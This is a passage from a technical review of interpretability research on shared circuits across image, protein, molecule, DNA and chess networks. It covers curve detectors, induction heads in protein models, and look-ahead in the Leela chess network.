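Olah and colleagues showed curve detectors in three other convolutional networks: AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They saw similar low-level features in InceptionV3 and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects. Many of these curve detectors also respond to short lines sticking out from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues list several possible explanations and favour none. This shared response strengthens the case for universality because nobody would have included it in the definition of a curve detector and searched for it.

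These matches are only between features. Olah and colleagues wrote that to show a shared circuit, a researcher would have to find matching features at several layers of several networks, then show that the weights between them have the same structure, which they had not done. In 2025, Longon's *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* still described networks unlike InceptionV1 as largely unexplored.

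Vision transformers are a harder test because they don't slide a grid of weights across the picture. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) covers CLIP, DINOv2 and a standard Vision Transformer trained on labelled photographs. It uses SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, and people labelled about 6,600 of the features. The standard Vision Transformer has curve features in an early layer that together cover every angle.

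The study also traces what feeds into these features. Its residual replacement model describes the running vector at each layer by its SAE features, then estimates how much each feature affects the output through each feature in the next layer. For an earlier feature $u$ and a later feature $d$, the estimate is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u'),$$

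where $m$ is the quantity to explain, such as the score for a class, and $u'$ is the median strength of $u$ across many pictures. Suppose $u$ is 2 units above its median, each unit of $u$ adds 0.5 to $d$, and each unit of $d$ adds 3 to the class score. Then the connection is worth 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. The search keeps the most important features in the last layer, then those in the layer before with the strongest connections to them, and so on back to the start.

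This search found that colour contrasts feed a line detector, which feeds a simple curve detector, and that both detectors feed a feature that responds to the upper half of a curve. InceptionV1 combines the same kinds of features in the same order, despite its very different architecture.

This is good evidence for a shared sequence of features, but it doesn't establish a shared circuit. InceptionV1's weights show where each piece of a curve has to lie. The residual replacement model averages each feature over all the patches and bypasses attention, so it shows which features contribute but not how the network fits the pieces together. A vision transformer may well fit them together differently from a convolutional network, which doesn't divide the image into patches. One of the transformer's earliest features detects L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid, but doesn't respond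 when a corner falls across several patches.

Later layers continue the progression from simple to complex. When the standard Vision Transformer recognises a Granny Smith apple, its most important features up to layer 5 respond to the colour green. Round shapes appear at layer 6 and round fruits at layer 8. At layer 9, a feature specific to Granny Smiths combines colour and shape, and it persists to the last layer. Circuits like this can also reveal reliance on misleading cues. The network partly relied on graffiti to recognise freight cars. In seven classes with this kind of problem, ablating the feature for the misleading cue made the network better at telling real examples from pictures that contained only that cue. The measure of separation rose from 0.854 to 0.904 (1 would be perfect), and overall accuracy barely changed.

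Faithfulness, averaged over circuits of different sizes, was 94% for the standard Vision Transformer, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP. For circuits made of neurons instead of SAE features, it was only 61%, 43% and 32%. But a simpler version of the feature search, closer to the usual method for language models, gave only 65%, 59% and 51%. Most of the improvement came from correcting the gradients, which are noisy in vision transformers. The same noise may explain why gradient-based searches did so badly on images in Żukowska and colleagues' comparison.

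### What 162 image networks have in common

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked beyond curves in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, comparing 162 networks, including 99 convolutional networks and 51 transformers. They examined each network's vectors in the layer just before its output.

Neurons in different networks don't line up, so Mahner and colleagues compared the networks by which pictures each one represents as similar. They used 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they calculated the similarity of photographs $i$ and $j$ as

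$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $z_i$ is the network's vector for photograph $i$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then approximated the whole table of similarities as $S \approx WW^{\top}$, where $W$ has a row for each photograph, 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, and its entries give the strength of that dimension in each photograph. One dimension might be strong in animals and another in red things.

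The agreement between a dimension $a$ in one network and a dimension $b$ in another is

$$\frac{(a \cdot b)^2}{\lVert a\rVert^2\,\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose there were only three photographs, of a dog, a cat and a cup. If a dimension in one network had the values (1, 1, 0) on them and a dimension in another had (1, 0.5, 0), the two dimensions' agreement would be 1.5² / (2 × 1.25) = 0.9. For every two networks, Mahner and colleagues matched the 50 dimensions of one with the 50 of the other, one to one, to maximize total agreement. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its matches in the other 161 networks, corrected so that chance agreement scores about 0.

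The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. The practical maximum is below 1, since two runs of the method on the same network typically score only about 0.84 against each other.

The most universal dimensions tend to correspond to kinds of objects or ideas. Mahner and colleagues showed people the 64 photographs that most strongly activated each of 1,059 representative dimensions. People saw no common theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. In 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared a kind of object or an idea, sometimes along with a similar look. Dimensions based on appearance alone, such as colour or texture, were about equally common at every level of universality.

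That is compatible with the evidence on curve detectors, which are near the start of a network and respond to small parts of a picture. A method that groups whole photographs near the end of the network would probably miss them. The choice of photographs could also favour dimensions based on kinds of objects. When Mahner and colleagues switched to photographs of objects in cluttered scenes, the networks kept much the same ranking (a correlation of 0.81), but those pictures still showed everyday objects.

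They also compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect.

| What differed | Networks | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 | no significant effect |
| Training task, with the same architecture and pictures | 23 | large: highest for recognising objects and scenes, lowest for two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise |
| Method of training without labels | 10 | higher for methods that compare pictures with one another, but not significantly |
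| Smaller or larger set of labelled pictures | 12 | no significant effect |
| Web collection used to train CLIP | 7 | unusually small differences |
| Faces or varied objects | 4 | 0.056 for faces alone, 0.102 to 0.106 for varied objects |

Size and accuracy made no clear difference either. Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality, but some of the groups they compared are too small to rule much out. For example, the gap between methods of training without labels was large but, with only ten networks, not statistically significant. The clearest differences came from training a network on a narrow task or narrow data. This suggests that networks become similar when their training requires them to tell many kinds of objects apart, whatever their architecture.

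The agreement is also only partial. Removing a model-specific dimension damages the reconstruction of a network's similarities about as much as removing a universal one. Two networks can both separate animals from tools and still differ in much of the rest of what they represent. Agreement near the output also doesn't show that the networks computed their results by the same steps. Image networks share some early features and many broad categories, but the evidence that they share circuits comes mainly from curves.

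### Circuits for whole classes

Żukowska and colleagues drew on language-model research to study circuits in image networks. They used Vi-CD, their edge-by-edge search, on two vision transformers, one trained on labelled photographs and the other OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. For each class, such as "zebra" or "church", they ran the search on 128 photographs that the network classified correctly. They list settings for 20 classes, nine of them dog breeds.

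In the network trained on labels, the circuits kept almost perfect accuracy on their class with fewer than 10% of the edges. Circuits found by gradient-based searches needed far more edges.

Similar classes have similar circuits. In OpenCLIP, the circuits for two breeds of corgi share many more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which is closest to the circuits for rifles. Circuits for two classes can also be merged. When Żukowska and colleagues searched directly for a circuit that tells two classes apart, the circuit they found mostly reused edges from the circuits for each class alone.

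The edges that start at attention heads vary most between searches, but in the protein model ESM-3, heads were more reproducible than neurons. Both results can be right, because a head can appear in every version of a circuit while its connections change.

The most practical test used pictures with words written on them. CLIP learns from captions, and a written word can override what a picture shows. Żukowska and colleagues wrote words such as "orange" and "church" on photographs of other things. With the 13 words in the main test, OpenCLIP gave the written word as its top answer about 39% of the time. To find the circuit responsible, they treated the picture with text as the original and the same picture without text as the corrupted version.

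They then worked out a direction $v$ for each component in the circuit, the average difference that the text made to its output. To repair the network, they changed each output $h$ to

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\left(0, \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right)v.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes any part of $h$ that points along $v$. For example, if $v$ is (1, 0), an output of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). An output that points away from $v$ does not change.

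| Added text | Misread as the written word | Correct with text | Correct without text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues chose the value of $\alpha$ that cut misreadings by 90%, so the size of that fall is less informative than the loss of ordinary accuracy, which was just over one percentage point for text on the picture itself but about seven for text along the border. Applying the same treatment to an equal number of edges outside the circuit didn't reduce misreadings until accuracy had fallen badly, so the circuit does seem to carry the effect of the text.

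A second test, which measured how often OpenCLIP matched harmless pictures with captions containing an inserted weapon word, gave a less clear result. Steering along the circuits for three kinds of gun cut the rate from 11.7% to about 5%, but steering along random edges also cut it, to about 9%. Steering along almost any set of edges would therefore have produced roughly 40% of the improvement.

### Is there a match with a language-model circuit?

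The closest match with language models is a type of feature that detects position. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes features that are active only in certain rows, columns or patches of a picture, whatever the picture shows, and compares them to position detectors in language models. The similarity probably arises because attention does not itself track the order of tokens, so both kinds of transformer usually add position information to them. In the Vision Transformer, sharp position features combine into broader ones, which help a later feature respond to the left side of an object.

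Żukowska and colleagues suggest that their circuits vary between searches because the network has several overlapping ways to do the same job, as researchers have found in language models. That may be partly right, but the circuits became more consistent when each search used more photographs, so some of the variation probably comes from the choice of photographs. Having backup routes is also a general property of a network, so an image network could have them without sharing any particular circuit with a language model.

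The method of finding circuits has clearly carried over to image networks. Neither study was designed to test whether image networks contain a specific language-model circuit, such as an induction head. Vi-CD identifies which components feed into which, but not what each attention head does, so it would list an induction head's connections without identifying it as an induction head. The residual replacement model bypasses attention, so it could not show an induction head at all.

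## Does the copying circuit of language models appear in protein models?

Much of the copying circuit also appears in protein models. Pomerants and colleagues found attention heads in two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, that perform the same function as induction heads in language models. In the protein models, though, these heads belong to a larger circuit, and some of its other parts relate to the chemistry of amino acids and have no counterpart in language models.

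### How a language model copies

An induction circuit completes the pattern A B … A with B. If a text mentions "Marta Kowalski" and later repeats "Marta", and each name is one token, the circuit predicts "Kowalski" in two steps.

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The running vector at "Kowalski" now also contains the information "preceded by Marta".
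2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the second "Marta" with this added information at each earlier token. The match is at "Kowalski", so the head attends there and copies "Kowalski" into the prediction.

In the attention formula, the query is "Marta", the matching key is "preceded by Marta", and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ pass on the identity of the token the head attends to. This mechanism does not depend on what the tokens mean, so researchers can find induction heads by giving a model a string of random tokens followed by a copy of it, and checking which heads attend from each token in the copy to the token that came after it in the original.

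Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, built the circuit by hand in the random starting weights of a small language model, then trained the model on 30 million words of English. It predicted text as well as a model that had first trained on 100 million other words of English and kept everything except its vocabulary. Besides the previous-token and induction heads, the circuit needed heads that copy the current token and an MLP that writes the same vector at every token. That constant vector lets a previous-token head attend by position alone. The advantage was temporary because ordinary models soon form their own circuits. The hand-built circuit also completes only short, exact repeats.

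### What induction heads do in larger models

Induction heads became well known because of a proposed link to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt without changing its weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued for this link, showing that the heads form abruptly early in training, just as in-context learning improves. Barez and colleagues add that ablating the heads damages in-context learning in small models that have attention but no MLPs.

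The link between induction heads and in-context learning is weaker in larger models. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a set of examples illustrates. The two groups hardly overlap, and ablation suggests that function-vector heads contribute most to learning from examples.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or names. The word heads attend to a word's last token, where its meaning tends to be stored. In Llama-2-7B, ablating the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation intact, while ablating the word heads damaged translation and synonym matching. With 32 token heads ablated, the model paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have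 copied exactly.

Induction heads are therefore best established as a mechanism for copying, which is also the task Pomerants and colleagues gave the protein models.

### Three kinds of repeat

Many proteins contain the same stretch of amino acids twice. The two copies often differ a little, because mutations have accumulated since the stretch was duplicated. Pomerants and colleagues tested the models on three kinds of sequence, each with one amino acid hidden:

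- random chains of 200 amino acids containing two identical stretches, each 10 to 30 long
- natural proteins with two identical stretches
- natural proteins whose two stretches differ at up to half of their positions.

In the approximate repeats, the hidden amino acid was always the same as its partner in the other copy, but at least one of its neighbours differed between the copies. The task therefore tests whether a model can find the matching position despite mutations, not whether it can predict a mutation.

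| Repeats | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| Random, identical | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Natural, identical | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Natural, approximate | 79.0% | 79.7% |

Most of the mistakes on approximate repeats came from short stretches with many differences. When 25% to 50% of positions differed, ESM-3 was right 45% of the time for stretches of up to 10 amino acids and 96% of the time for stretches longer than 25. A short stretch has few neighbouring amino acids to compare, so a few mutations can hide the match.

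### One circuit for exact and approximate repeats

Pomerants and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each task, keeping the smallest set of attention heads and MLPs that reached 85% faithfulness. In ESM-3, the circuit contained about 14% of these components for identical repeats and 17% for approximate ones. In ESM-C, it contained about 25% for every task.

The three circuits share most of their components. The circuit for approximate repeats worked at least as well on identical repeats as the circuits found on them, but those circuits lost some performance on approximate repeats. An exact match is the easiest case of an approximate match, so it makes sense for the models to have one mechanism for both.

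To work out what the attention heads do, Pomerants and colleagues took the heads that recurred reliably across searches and measured properties such as where each one attends and how strongly it favours particular amino acids. They then sorted the heads automatically into three groups.

| Attention heads | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
| In the whole network | 1,152 | 648 |
| Consistently in the circuit | 149 | 102 |
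| Attend a fixed distance away | 99 | 62 |
| Favour certain amino acids | 43 | 28 |
| Induction heads | 7 | 12 |

The induction heads are clearly distinct from the other two groups. A head's induction score is the average of two measurements: how much the head attends from each amino acid to its partner in the other copy, and how strongly the head's output favours the amino acid it attends to most from the blank. The seven induction heads in ESM-3 average 0.65, while each of the other groups averages less than 0.05. The boundary between those other two groups is less certain in ESM-C, where two groups did better than three on one standard test.

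An attention pattern alone is weak evidence that a head matters, as the title of *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) suggests. This is less of a problem for Pomerants and colleagues, who selected heads for their effect on the answer before looking at where those heads attend.

### From the blank to the answer

In the earlier example, one copy of the repeat reads RLRHQLSFYG_PFALG and the other reads KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG. The missing amino acid is V. Pomerants and colleagues propose that the models find it in three stages.

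In the early layers, position heads gather information from amino acids a fixed number of places to the left or right. Both the blank and the V have F, Y and G just before them. The amino acid just after them is P in one copy and A in the other, but the next four are the same. The running vectors at the blank and at the V therefore come to contain much the same information about the surrounding amino acids.

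MLP neurons add information about the chemistry of amino acids. Some respond to a single amino acid, and others to groups that often replace one another in evolution. For example, one neuron is active on both isoleucine (I) and valine (V), which have similar chemistry. Such neurons can make two stretches of sequence look alike even where a mutation has changed an amino acid. Many of the groups match those in BLOSUM62, a substitution matrix biologists use to align proteins, although neither model was trained to reproduce it.

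In the middle layers, the induction heads attend from the blank to the V and copy it. The logit lens shows that these heads are the first group to raise the score of the correct answer. Position heads have little direct effect on the output, which fits the idea that they prepare the match for the induction heads.

In the last layers, neurons for individual amino acids adjust the final probabilities. The heads that favour certain amino acids also contribute a little.

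The circuit is sparse at the level of neurons too. Keeping only the most important 3% or so of neurons in each MLP of ESM-3's circuit preserved about 80% faithfulness. Reaching the same level in ESM-C required about 7%.

Some neurons in protein models work against copying. They activate inside repeated stretches, in roughly the same layers as the induction heads, and often lower the score of the correct answer. Language models also have neurons that respond to repetition, but a closer parallel in effect may be a different kind of component, the copy-suppression attention heads that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes in GPT-2 Small. When the model is already confident about a word from earlier in the text, these heads lower that word's score, which makes the model's confidence more accurate. The protein neurons might also reduce overconfidence.

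### How two-way attention changes the circuit

To continue repeated text, a language model has to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. At the second "Marta", the induction head attends to the token right after the first "Marta". ESM-3 and ESM-C fill in missing amino acids using the whole protein sequence, so their induction heads attend directly to the matching position in the other copy of a repeat, whether that copy comes earlier or later.

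Protein models also have to find the match differently. In the language example, the current token is "Marta", so the head can search for earlier occurrences of it. A blank has no amino acid to search for, so the model must identify the blank's place from its neighbours. This may be why the protein circuit has so many position heads, which reach in both directions, while the textbook circuit needs only a previous-token head. The difference is partly one of degree, because attention in language models can also reach several tokens back. In a repeat of the 2022 work on small models, Redwood Research found induction heads that match two tokens in a row before copying the third.

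Copying from approximate repeats in the protein models also differs from translation in Feucht and colleagues' experiments. A language model that translates a word matches its meaning and produces a different token, while the protein model copies the same amino acid, even though the surrounding ones may differ. The closest analogue in language would be filling in a missing word in a quotation when a few of the words around it are wrong.

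This form of matching weakens when the two copies differ too much. Pomerants and colleagues gradually mutated one copy of an identical repeat, leaving the amino acid that corresponded to the blank unchanged, and estimated how much the induction heads contributed. For stretches of 10 amino acids, their contribution fell sharply once 30% to 40% of the copy had changed. For stretches of 30, it did not fall sharply until 75% to 80% had changed.

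Insertions and deletions lower the models' accuracy more than substitutions do. When the hidden amino acid was next to a gap in the alignment, accuracy fell to 43% for ESM-3 and 48% for ESM-C. A plausible explanation is that a missing amino acid shifts everything after it by one place, so heads that gather information from neighbours at fixed distances would no longer collect matching information. The circuit analysis by Pomerants and colleagues does not test this explanation, because they excluded these cases after the models did so badly on them.

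### What differs between the two protein models

ESM-3 and ESM-C share broadly the same mechanism but differ in some details. ESM-3 has neurons that respond to glycine and proline, two amino acids that disrupt the spiral shapes found in many proteins, while ESM-C has none that match this category. ESM-3 has 13 attention heads that both favour certain amino acids and attend more sharply inside repeats, compared with three in ESM-C.

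ESM-3 was trained on protein sequences, structures and descriptions of function, while ESM-C was trained only on sequences. Pomerants and colleagues suggest that the extra training explains these differences. It may, but the models also differ in size, and comparing two models can't separate the possible causes. Both models also belong to the same family, so looking for the circuit in another developer's protein model would be useful, especially one that processes sequences from left to right.

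### Why text and proteins might share a circuit

Text and protein sequences both contain repeats. People reuse names and phrases, and an error in copying DNA can duplicate part of a gene, leaving a spare copy that is free to mutate. In either kind of data, if several tokens match an earlier stretch, the next one probably matches too. A network that uses this pattern makes better predictions, and attention makes the pattern simple to use because it can compare distant tokens directly.

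Fittschen and colleagues trained language models with the same architecture on different data, and their results support the idea that the data affects whether the circuit forms. It formed in models trained on English, German or Turkish, and even in models trained on English with every word replaced by its part of speech. It didn't form in models trained on an artificial language of brackets, where every opening bracket needs a closing one but the order is otherwise largely random. In that language, copying what followed an earlier bracket does little to help a model predict what comes next.

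So attention alone does not guarantee an induction circuit. Repetition in the training data is a good candidate for what else is needed, though text and brackets differ in other ways too. The protein result fits this explanation, but ESM-3 and ESM-C are also transformers, so it doesn't show what a different architecture would learn from the same repeats.

The circuit can also form in different places. Three models that started with identical attention and MLP weights, but differed in their vocabulary and the order of their training data, had no induction heads in the same positions. The protein and language circuits share a method of finding a match and copying from it.

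### Matching without copying in molecules

Molecules can also be written as text, and this text requires a different kind of matching. In the notation SMILES, parentheses enclose a branch, and two identical digits mark the atoms that close a ring. For example, C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbon atoms. In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained a small left-to-right transformer on drug-like molecules and looked for heads that match closing symbols with opening ones.

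Researchers measured how much each head attends from a closing symbol to the correct opening one. They then ablated the head and counted how many of 10,000 generated molecules were valid. Without ablation, nearly all were valid.

| Ablated head | Attention to the correct opening symbol | Valid molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Third layer, ring digits | 30.7% | 79.6% |
| Second layer, ring digits | 3.3% | 25.4% |
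| Third layer, parentheses | 49.0% | 63.7% |
| Random head (average of 10) | not measured | 90.3% |

The attention head that best locates the opening digit matters much less than an earlier head that barely attends to it. The two don't form a pair like the previous-token and induction heads, because the head that locates the digit is in the later layer and can't feed the earlier one at the same token. Varadi and colleagues suggest that the earlier head applies a rule of thumb while the later one tracks open rings.

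These heads help the model follow a grammar, which is more like matching brackets in computer code than like induction. The model also tracks how many more bonds each atom can form, a quantity specific to chemistry. A linear probe reads this number from the fourth layer's output with 99% accuracy. Adding the corresponding direction to the residual stream makes double and triple bonds more likely, although it rarely changes which bond the model outputs.

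### A first circuit for single cells

Single-cell models are trained on measurements of which genes are active in individual cells. Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues (2025) studied one called C2S in *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*. C2S represents a cell as a list of its genes from most to least active, as if they were words in a sentence. It uses the architecture and tokenizer of the language model Pythia, and its training included summaries of biology papers, so it is closer to a language model than ESM-3 is.

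The researchers used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input instead of reconstructing the input. Transcoders let researchers trace which features in one layer contribute to features in the next. For one cell that C2S correctly labelled as coming from the lining of an artery, the trace led back to three genes, *VWF*, *PTPRB* and *SPARCL1*, all associated with that type of cell.

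This result is sensible, but it comes from a single cell and a rough approximation of the model. Replacing the MLPs with transcoders raised the prediction loss from 2.48 to 4.63, so the typical probability of the correct token fell to about a ninth of its original value. Removing the MLPs raised the loss to 12.67. Only seven of 20 randomly chosen features corresponded to particular genes or gene families. Others responded to fragments of names, such as the "OL" in *GOLGA4* and *GOLPH3*, which reflects the borrowed tokenizer rather than biology. The circuit links genes to a cell type and is not evidence of an induction head.

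### Learning from examples in DNA

DNA would be a good place to look for induction heads, since genomes contain many repeats and the DNA model Evo 2 combines attention with convolutional layers. The published evidence so far concerns Evo 2's behaviour. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, gave the model short puzzles written in DNA letters. One letter stood for 0 and another for 1, so 10110101 might become ACAACACA. Each prompt contained several pairs of strings related by a hidden rule, such as "copy" or "reverse", followed by a new string for the model to transform.

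With 128 examples, the two larger Evo 2 models got more than 40% of answers exactly right. The largest model copied a new string correctly in 62.5% of trials and swapped the string's 0s and 1s correctly just as often. Each figure comes from only eight trials, but swapping the digits requires more than copying. Even successful copying wouldn't show that a model has an induction head, because a head that always attends seven letters back could also do it.

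The models might have achieved some of these results by using the mix of possible answers rather than the rule. Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, tested this by shuffling the answers among the examples. Evo 2 scored 33% with the correct pairs and 15% with shuffled ones. The protein model ProGen2, which reads from left to right, scored 26% and 17%, and the language model Qwen3 scored 30% and 16%. Models of images, time series and number sequences also did better with the correct pairs. A chess model showed no benefit and a music model gained about one percentage point, but both models were small and might have done better if the puzzles had been written differently.

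The rules that benefited most from correct examples were similar in five of the six kinds of data, all except images. The match was closest between DNA and proteins, with a rank correlation of 0.89. A shared mechanism could explain the similarity, but Breslow and colleagues distinguish inferring a rule from the copying that induction heads do.

*Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics* (2026) argues that DNA models make little use of links between tokens because DNA is so hard to predict from its surroundings. Long repeats could be an exception, because they make the next letter much easier to predict. Testing this would require a circuit search like the one Pomerants and colleagues ran on protein models. Breslow and colleagues left such a search to future work in their study of Evo 2.

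## Do game-playing networks look ahead internally?

A network can copy by finding something already in its input, but whether a chess move is good can depend on positions that haven't arisen yet. Most chess programs therefore search, trying a move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply. Leela's engine also searches, and runs its neural network on the positions it reaches. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without search, so it had to choose a move in a single pass. A slightly smaller Leela network, also without search, has reached ratings above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs.

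Leela, a chess network, could play well by recognising patterns. A knight that attacks two pieces at once is often well placed, and a network could learn to favour such positions without working out what happens next. Jenner and colleagues looked for signs that Leela also represents future moves and uses them. Looking ahead differs from keeping track of the current board, which Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of Othello moves, has to do.

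### A knight sacrifice

In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6. Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, it should represent something about h4 while choosing the first move.

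"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested for look-ahead in Leela with activation patching, which copied activations from an altered board, different only at h6, into Leela's run on the original. In the early layers, patching h6 lowered the odds of the correct knight move the most, as expected, because the boards differ only there. In the last layers, patching g6 had the largest effect, because Leela computes the knight move's score partly from that square. In the middle layers, the largest effect came from patching h4, the square Leela's rook would move to on its following turn.

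The same order held on average across about 22,500 puzzles. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88. Log odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, so a fall of 1.88 would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues excluded the altered square and the first move's target, then took whichever of the other 61 squares lowered the log odds most in each puzzle. Those falls averaged only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%.

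The information on h4 still has to reach g6 to affect the knight move. When Jenner and colleagues patched attention heads one at a time, head L12H12, in layer 12, had a much larger average effect than any other. It often attends from the first move's target square to the third move's, and so carries information from a later move back to an earlier one. Each head in Leela has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights. Zeroing only the weight from the first move's target square to the third's lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had much less effect. In most puzzles the single weight mattered less, so Leela must have other routes for this information.

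Leela also has heads that follow the moves of one kind of piece. Among its 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. The network's design makes such heads easy to learn, because the input for each square includes a list of the squares that some piece could reach from it. These heads could help Leela work out what a rook would attack once it stood on h4. To test this, they took puzzles that continue beyond the third move and blocked the heads for the piece making that move from carrying information out of the move's target square. They left open the link back to the square the piece came from, so that Leela could still represent the move. The log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

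Finally, they trained a probe to name the third move's target. Given the first move's target square $t_1$, the probe scores every square $y$ as

$$\text{score}(y) = h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1},$$

where $h$ is a square's running vector and $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices. An attention head compares a query with a key in the same way, so the probe imitates what L12H12 seems to do. After layer 12 it picked the right square in 92% of puzzles, compared with at most 15% for probes on a copy of Leela with random weights. The patching and ablation results show that Leela also uses this information.

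### What the choice of puzzles limits

Jenner and colleagues kept 2.5% of 900,000 puzzles. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network gave any of the player's winning moves more than a 10% chance, since a simple rule of thumb might then be enough to solve it. They also discarded it if Leela gave any of those moves less than 50%, because there is no reason to look inside a network for the right continuation if it doesn't find it. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%. Otherwise the third move would depend on an unpredictable reply.

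The 92% therefore applies to difficult positions that Leela solves and where the opponent's reply is fairly obvious. The obvious reply may also explain why patching the second move's square had no comparable effect.

The filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, as in the knight puzzle, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17%, where zeroing the single weight in L12H12 had less effect than zeroing all the others. The experiments provide good evidence that Leela looks ahead in sharp tactical positions, but little evidence about quiet ones. They also follow a single line of play, so they can't show whether Leela compares different lines.

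### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined both questions with the same version of Leela. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The knight puzzle has the pattern 112, because its first two moves land on one square and its third lands on another. L12H12 mattered most for this pattern. In three-move puzzles where the first two moves land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

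In longer puzzles, probes partly recovered the target squares of the fifth and seventh moves. Accuracy fell with distance, and for the seventh move (the player's fourth turn) it was low but still better than on a random network. L12H12 also seems to carry information back from the fifth move, most clearly when moves three to five repeat the pattern of the knight puzzle. Cruz takes this as a sign that Leela uses the same mechanism at several depths. Another head, L12H17, plays a similar role in some longer lines, particularly those that don't end in checkmate.

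To study how Leela chooses between alternatives, Cruz found 609 positions with two good first moves, each of which Leela gave a probability of about one half. Patching the first square of one line consistently raised the odds of the other line, and patching the square of one line's third move often did the same. Leela's choice therefore seems to depend on how both lines continue, since the second result would be odd if it compared only the two immediate moves. Cruz leaves open whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching, and the experiments don't rule out pattern matching.

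A newer Leela network, BT4, appears to evaluate rival moves in parallel. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) replaced both the MLPs and the attention layers with sparse approximations, so that every step of the computation ran through features. They then picked the 100 features with the most influence on each candidate move. The lists for the network's top two moves shared about 7% of their combined features, and only 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move. In those clear-cut positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, but features for the rival move by only 2%. One example also showed look-ahead of the kind Jenner and colleagues described.

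### Correct moves that Leela drops

Lin and colleagues also examined a position in which White can checkmate immediately by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's g2 pawn, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the queen move to 91.7%. Ablating the feature that detects the g2 pawn, while leaving the pawn on the board, had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defence.

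Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of positions where the version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues had studied fails in this way. They used their adapted logit lens to read provisional moves from each layer. The last three layers account for most of the gain in playing strength, but the late layers also lose some correct answers. They call a position a forgotten puzzle when a middle layer ranks the right move first but the final output doesn't.

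These puzzles are common. Jenner and colleagues' filters left 23,601 solved puzzles and 8,648 forgotten ones. Nearly half of the forgotten ones end in checkmate. In every one of them, Leela would have given each later winning move a probability above 50% if someone had played the earlier ones for it. Leela's second output estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of cases this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move Leela chose.

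Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments and found that look-ahead still works in these positions, so a breakdown in look-ahead does not seem to explain the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers. Cutting the single link in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones.

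What the forgotten puzzles share is risk. About 87% of the solutions involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases Leela played a quiet move instead. To see where this caution comes from, Sandmann and colleagues borrowed formulas that the chess program Stockfish 8 used to score things such as the safety of the king. For each layer $\ell$ they computed

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m,$$

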